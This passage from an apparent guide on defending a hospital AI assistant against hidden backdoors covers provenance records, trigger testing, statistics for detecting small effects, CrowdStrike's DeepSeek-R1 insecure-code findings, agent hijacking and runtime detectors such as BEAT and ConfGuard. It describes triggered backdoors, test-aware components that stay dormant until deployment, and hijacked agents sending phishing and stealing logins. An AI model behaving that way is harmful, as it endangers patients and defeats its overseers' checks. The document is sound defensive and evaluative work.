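The hospital's model passes all these checks but still gives the wrong dose when a prompt contains the trigger. The hashes match, the signature belongs to the company, and the bill of materials lists the dataset with the correct hash. The hardware's statement confirms that the listed code ran on the dataset, and an outsider who repeats the quantization gets the same file. Google promised in its announcement that signing would let users verify that they have "exactly the model that was created by the developers", and the hospital does have that model.

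None of the records is false. The intruder acted before the company made the first of them, so they all describe the altered data accurately. If the tampering had happened elsewhere, some of them would have helped:

| Tampering | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|
| A hub replaces the published file | The developer's hash or signature |
| An insider swaps the weights between training and publication | A signed hash from the end of training |
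| A contractor alters the weights during quantization | An exact rebuild from the signed weights |
| The developer secretly trains on undeclared data | A proof of training |
| An intruder alters the data before the developer records it | None, unless a hash of the clean data exists |
| The developer plants the behaviour using declared data | None |

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because of the second case. Early records would also help with the fifth. If the company had hashed its data in February, the April hash would have differed, but someone would still have had to notice the difference and ask why.

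### Country of origin

Some buyers and lawmakers judge a model by the country it comes from. In the United States, much of the debate over a model's origin is about Chinese open-weight models.

Relying on a supplier that is hard to replace can be risky even if its product has no backdoor. A supplier's country may also be evidence of motive, because a government can put pressure on companies in its territory, and states are among the attackers most likely to want hidden behaviour aimed at a few targets. How DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen behave on certain political subjects fits this concern, but it does not establish that anyone planted a backdoor.

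But a model's origin does not show whether it contains a hidden condition. An outsider can poison an American developer's data or hijack its publishing account. Most shared models also have more than one origin. Jane Street's three large puzzle models contained backdoors that an American firm had added to a Chinese base model. If the hospital replaced a Chinese base model with an American one, it would still have the foreign university's adapter, the public dataset and a stranger's chat template.

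A rule about origin also depends on provenance records, because a buyer cannot tell where a repackaged model came from if nobody documented its base model. Origin seems a reasonable factor in deciding how thoroughly to test a component for sensitive work, but it is a poor substitute for testing, especially if buyers skip testing because a component comes from an approved country.

### Tracing a fault and recalling a component

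Truong-Le and colleagues classify provenance checks and signing as preventive controls, meant to stop an attack from getting in. Across all the safeguards in their review, researchers had directly tested only 278 of 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack. The Miasma packages passed the usual provenance checks, but SafeDep could use the same provenance records on the day of the attack to list every malicious version and identify the repositories and branches they came from.

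Red Hat's final bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), traces the attack to a GitHub account that the attackers had taken over through a malicious code editor extension. Red Hat then searched its build and dependency records to find out who was affected. It found no product that contained a compromised version and told customers they did not need to do anything. Without those records, it would have had to inspect the products themselves or ask every customer to check.

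Records can also help a hospital narrow down the cause of a fault it finds itself. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose, and the hospital has saved and hashed the base model, the version with the adapter, the fine-tuned version and the quantized file. Staff can run the same prompt on each. If only the last two give the wrong dose, the public medical dataset becomes the main suspect, but fine-tuning can also activate behaviour that someone planted in the base model or the adapter.

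If the company later withdraws its base model, a hospital with a bill of materials can look up whether it uses the affected version. The hospital can find its own quantized copies only if it recorded which model they came from. Other publishers may have built on the same base model without naming it, in which case their users would have no record to search.

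## Testing in the deployment that will use the component

The assistant could give certain patients the wrong dose even if every record for the hospital's model were accurate. Someone has to run the assistant under the conditions that trigger the fault to discover it. Most of those conditions are present whenever the hospital uses the system, so $p$ in the sampling formula is far larger for a test there than for a public test.

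The security company AISLE trained five open-weight models to add a harmless extra line of code when they repaired files from one open-source project, then gave each model 941 repair tasks. The line appeared in all 613 repairs to that project and in none of the 328 repairs to other software, some of which was very similar to the targeted project. The models also fixed the original fault every time. A company working on the targeted project could have found the extra line in its first test, while a company testing only on other projects would have seen nothing wrong. AISLE designed both the backdoor and the test, so a backdoor made by someone else might be less reliable.

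### A test plan for the hospital assistant

The hospital should test the finished assistant, because any simplified version may leave out the trigger.

| What to cover | How the hospital runs the test | What it compares the results with |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Use the final quantized file, with its chat template and the live software | The copy saved before quantization |
| Hardware | Use the production server | The same file on another type of processor |
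| Instructions and names | Use the live standing instructions, including the hospital's name, departments and staff roles | The same prompts with another hospital's details |
| Patients and documents | Use records from every department, age group and common treatment | The same records with one detail changed |
| Dates | Set the system to today, weekends, month ends and several future dates | The same questions on an ordinary past date |
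| Tools | Connect copies of the laboratory and prescribing systems in an isolated environment | The actions that the task requires |
| Live use | Start with a small share of requests | Clinicians' own decisions |
| Updates | Repeat the tests when any part changes | Saved results from the last approved version |

The table has a hardware row because identical weight files can produce different actions on different machines, as CertiK demonstrated. To test dates, the tester has to change both the clock that the software reads and any date typed into the prompt.

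The hospital should start with prompts that are realistic in every respect, because these are the most likely to meet a condition aimed at the hospital. A few dozen may be enough if the fault occurs often. A program can check any doses against the hospital's list of approved drugs, but a pharmacist or doctor would have to read the summaries.

### Changing one factor at a time

If the assistant makes mistakes under real conditions, the hospital still has to find out whether something about its own deployment causes them. It can do this with *matched pairs*, which are pairs of tests that differ in only one contextual factor. For example, two prompts could ask about the same child and drug, with one naming the hospital and the other naming a different hospital.

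Replacing a detail is better than deleting it. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from requests for security-related code. Even with no attacker involved, which element was missing and where it had stood in the prompt significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code. A hospital that deleted its name might therefore be measuring the effect of a shorter sentence. As a control, it should also swap the names of two unrelated hospitals to see how much the answers vary anyway.

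The choice of starting prompt matters if the trigger combines several factors. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose only when the prompt names the hospital, the patient is a child and the month is December. Adding these details separately to a bare prompt will never reveal the fault. If the tester instead starts with a realistic prompt containing all three and changes only one detail in each version, the fault will appear in the original and disappear with each change. With ten factors, this takes 11 versions of the prompt, whereas trying every combination of two values for each factor would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The method works only if the starting prompt meets the whole condition, so the hospital needs several starting prompts covering different kinds of patients and times of year.

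### How many responses a comparison needs

A planted behaviour that appears every time is easy to see. It takes many more responses to detect a small rise in a fault that is already common. Let $p_1$ be the share of faulty outputs in the ordinary context and $p_2$ the share in the suspect one. The number of independent responses needed in each condition is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

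The two $z$ values set how often the test may be wrong. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, which gives $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$. A test with 80% *power* has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which gives $z_\beta=0.84$. The square of their sum is about 7.85, so detecting a rise from 20% to 27% takes

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(0.160+0.197)}{0.07^2} \approx 570$$

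responses per condition, or about 1,140 in all.

| Rise in faulty outputs | Responses per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | About 80 |
| 20% to 27% | About 570 |
| 1% to 5% | About 280 |
| 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |

Matched pairs can reduce these numbers, because some tasks are hard in any context and others are easy. Only pairs with exactly one faulty output provide evidence of a difference. Suppose in 11% of pairs only the suspect context produces a fault, and in 4% only the ordinary context does. This is still a rise of seven points, but about 240 pairs are enough to detect it. If the outputs in each pair were unrelated, the hospital would need roughly as many pairs as the first formula gives.

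Testing many factors also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The hospital should therefore treat the first round's results as provisional and retest each flagged factor on new prompts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a field example. The security firm CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 by running the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

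The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. They told the model it was a code-generating assistant and added phrases about whom the code was for, such as a healthcare provider or a company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 versions of this instruction and ran every task five times with each, which gave 250 responses per version.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when its instructions contained no added phrase. Lawfare reports a corresponding rate of 16% for a Western open-weight model. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. None of these phrases was relevant to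 the programming tasks.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result had a working sign-up page and an administration panel, but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. Every repeated attempt produced an application with severe flaws. Similar requests for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws.

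#### Strength of the evidence

If each figure comes from 250 independent responses, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence from a single planned comparison, but comparing the other 120 versions with the baseline would produce about six differences significant at the 5% level by chance. A test of this size would also miss a rise from 20% to 27% more than half the time.

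The evidence for the political phrases may be stronger when results are averaged over many contexts. CrowdStrike may have combined each of eight geopolitical phrases with 12 general contexts, which would fit its list of phrases. This would give 3,000 responses for each geopolitical phrase, but the company did not publish the average for each one.

Another language model judged the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of 85 responses that a person had also scored. If it made mistakes at that rate on both secure and insecure code, a true rise from 20% to 27% would be measured as a rise from about 25% to 31%. Detecting it would then take about 960 responses per condition instead of 570.

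#### Deliberate planting or a side effect

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese government positions may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which affected the code it writes. When narrow training causes unrelated bad behaviour, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*.

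The results seem to fit a side effect better than deliberate planting. The increase was modest and appeared with several related subjects. In one example, the code for a financial institution in Tibet was both insecure and invalid, so it would have been little use to an attacker who wanted a working program with a hidden weakness. But the results do not rule out deliberate planting, because someone who wanted to be able to deny it might also choose a small, unreliable effect.

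DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its written reasoning sometimes included a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Because the researchers used the raw model, the refusals must have come from the weights. This supports the idea that training made the model treat the subject differently, though it does not explain the insecure code.

A deployer can reject a model that writes worse code for its organisation without knowing whether anyone intended it to. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant thoroughly in the environment where it will work and warns against relying on public, general-purpose benchmarks.

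### Replications and official evaluations

An attempt to reproduce the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that two of the prominent political phrases and a control phrase produced no noticeable difference over 20 tasks with five runs each. Simpler yes-or-no grading did not change this, nor did a separate set of 282 programming problems graded by an automated code checker instead of a language model.

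These tests were probably too small. With 100 responses per condition, the chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 27% is about 21%, and with 282 it is about 50%. The first test had a good chance of detecting a rise to 40%, so the result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

The replication also had a much higher baseline. Its judge rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable without the political phrases, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the responses agreed that the code was wildly insecure. Differences in the two teams' tasks or grading evidently affected the results far more than the political phrases did. gersonkroiz acknowledges having no security background and notes that CrowdStrike left out many experimental details.

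*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested newer models in May 2026 by comparing the code they wrote for a neutral user with the code they wrote for a US government agency.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for the US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

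Booz Allen found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Its figures lack confidence intervals. According to the study's technical appendix, the firm could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over the five models and 27 short descriptions of the user, that would be fewer than eight runs per combination.

Some of the longer user descriptions were not properly matched either. The description of an American defence contractor mentioned strict security standards and code reviews, while the neutral one mentioned neither. A difference in results between the two could therefore come from the request for security rather than the user's nationality. The firm's refusal tests were better designed because they paired tasks about China with nearly identical ones about Russia.

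Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government use, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the firm sells AI evaluation services. The study supports the broader claim that code quality can depend on the user's stated identity, but it only weakly supports CrowdStrike's particular result, since DeepSeek's newer model changed by just 5%.

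The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not appear to have published a test of CrowdStrike's finding. In September 2025 CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models, including R1, repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Its announced findings also covered ability, cost and resistance to malicious instructions, but not whether the models' code became less secure when the stated user changed.

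A separate test of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, is closer to a matched comparison because it varied the language of the questions. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A deployer who tested it only in English would have underestimated this behaviour for Chinese-speaking users. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes that open-weight model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

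### Watching what tools do

If an assistant can act through tools, reading its replies is not enough. The replies would not have revealed the copies that postmark-mcp sent.

The hospital can connect the assistant to copies of its systems that contain invented patient records, and to a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test. It can then record every tool call, changed file and attempted network connection, and compare them with what the task required. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could hijack agents, and in its simulated environment hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models.

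The test environment should closely resemble the live system, because a malicious connector could check for signs of a test network, as SUNBURST did. The copies should have realistic machine names, user accounts and records, and run the same software versions as the live system. Some connectors need to contact their vendor's servers, so the hospital cannot always isolate them completely. It could give such a connector a separate account containing only invented data.

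Limits on permissions reduce the damage from behaviour that the tests miss. The hospital's assistant needs access to laboratory results for the patient on the screen, but not to the whole database. It can draft a prescription without permission to issue one, and it does not need to run commands on the server. A separate program should enforce these limits, because instructions in the prompt do not restrict a compromised connector.

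A limit has to match the possible harm. A firewall that allowed connections only to Postmark might not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails, because the copies could also be sent through Postmark. A rule restricting who could receive emails would have been more useful. Neither rule would catch a wrong dose in a draft prescription that a busy doctor signed without checking.

### Staged rollout and updates

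Even a careful test set will miss some things that happen in a working hospital. In a *staged rollout*, the hospital first runs the assistant on live requests without showing its answers to clinicians. It then uses the assistant for a small share of requests, with someone checking each answer, and expands that share only if the results are good.

Suppose the hospital expects 1,000 requests a day and 1% of them would trigger a planted fault. A full launch would produce about ten bad answers a day, while a pilot with 5% of requests would produce about one every two days. Over two weeks, the pilot would cover 700 requests and would almost certainly trigger the fault at least once.

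This calculation assumes that the pilot includes the same mixture of requests as the rest of the hospital. If the trigger concerns children and the pilot takes place on an adult ward, the trigger may never appear. Taking a small share of requests from every department would avoid this. The pilot should also last longer than a week, since SUNBURST stayed dormant for about two weeks. The hospital needs to keep its previous system ready so that it can switch back as soon as someone finds a serious fault.

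Approval should apply to one combination of weights, template, connectors, software and hardware. The hospital can prevent unexpected updates by fixing the version of each component and checking its hash before use. For postmark-mcp, that would have kept version 1.0.15 in place until someone examined 1.0.16.

Repeating the whole plan for every small update would be expensive. After a connector update, the hospital could compare the new code with the old and rerun the tool tests, along with a few dozen realistic prompts. It should run the full set of model tests after any change to the weights, conversion or hardware. Some prompts should stay the same so that staff can compare versions, but others should be new, to cover new drugs, staff and events.

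### Detectors that run during use

A detector can also check live requests for triggers that earlier tests missed. BEAT, which Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, introduced, looks for inputs that switch off a model's safety training. It does not need the model's weights. It first sends the model a harmful request, called a probe, that the model normally refuses. Then it sends the probe again with the user's input attached. If $M(\cdot\mid p)$ describes the model's possible replies to the probe $p$, the detector flags input $x$ when

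$$D\big(M(\cdot\mid p),\,M(\cdot\mid p+x)\big) > \epsilon$$

where $D$ measures how much the replies differ and $\epsilon$ is the chosen cutoff. In practice, BEAT estimates the difference from the first ten words of ten replies to each version. An ordinary input hardly changes the refusals, while one containing the trigger makes the model much more likely to answer the probe.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's output instead. It reports that backdoored models write a memorised sentence with unusually steady confidence. Its detector stops the answer when the model has given each of ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%, which puts the probability of the whole run above $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Ordinary text usually contains a point where several words could come next, which resets the count.

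| | BEAT | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or outputs detected | 100% with the cutoff set for 5% false alarms | 94% to 99.8% on average, depending on model and dataset |
| False alarms | 5% at that cutoff | 1.4% to 18.6% on average |
| Cost in the timing tests | 0.88 seconds per input | Average response time rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds |
| Planted behaviour it can detect | Answering requests the model would normally refuse | Writing a fixed, memorised sequence |

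The tests covered different attacks, so the two sets of figures do not show which detector is better. When Yi and colleagues tried a trigger based on sentence structure, BEAT's AUC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones fell to 93.7%, from an average of 99.6% in the main tests. Using three probes raised it to 96.5%. ConfGuard needs no additional memory or second model, which would make it easier for a hospital to run on its existing server.

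At 1,000 requests a day, a 5% false positive rate means about 50 false alarms. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 500 false alarms for every real one. ConfGuard might raise more false alarms on medical summaries, because a model fine-tuned on the hospital's records may reproduce standard warnings word for word. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's previous training on similar data caused the high false positive rate in one of their tests.

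Neither detector is designed for the hospital's most worrying case, a backdoor that changes 5 milligrams to 50. Such a backdoor need not affect refusals, and the wrong number is too short to form a run of ten tokens. An independent dose checker would be more useful because it can detect an impossible dose, whatever caused it. It would still miss a dose that is normally acceptable but wrong for a particular patient.

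BEAT also compares two prompts, so it may miss a trigger that is in both. If the hospital's name is in the standing instructions, the name could switch off refusals with or without the user's input, and the comparison would show little difference. The hospital could notice this while choosing a probe, though, because the model would answer harmful requests it should refuse.

### Cost, privacy and later conditions

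Testing one realistic context and ten variations, with 570 responses each, would produce 6,270 responses. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each would need 209 hours to review them. Matched pairs that needed only 240 responses per version would reduce this to 88 hours. Automated checks can save much of this time, but only for faults they have been written to detect. The hospital could begin with the contexts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as prescriptions for children, and accept less certainty about routine summaries.

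Privacy rules may also prevent testers from using real records. Removing personal details protects patients but also removes names, places and dates that a targeted trigger might use. Invented records can include the hospital's real name and departments, and realistic dates, without describing real people, but they will still lack some combinations of details. Where the law permits, the hospital could test the component with a smaller set of real records on its own server, with the same access controls as the live system and no outside connections.

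Testers cannot include an event that nobody has anticipated, or a cryptographic key that a third party has not yet released. A clean result may not hold after the hospital adds a department or changes its standing instructions. A component may also detect signs of a test and behave normally until real use begins.
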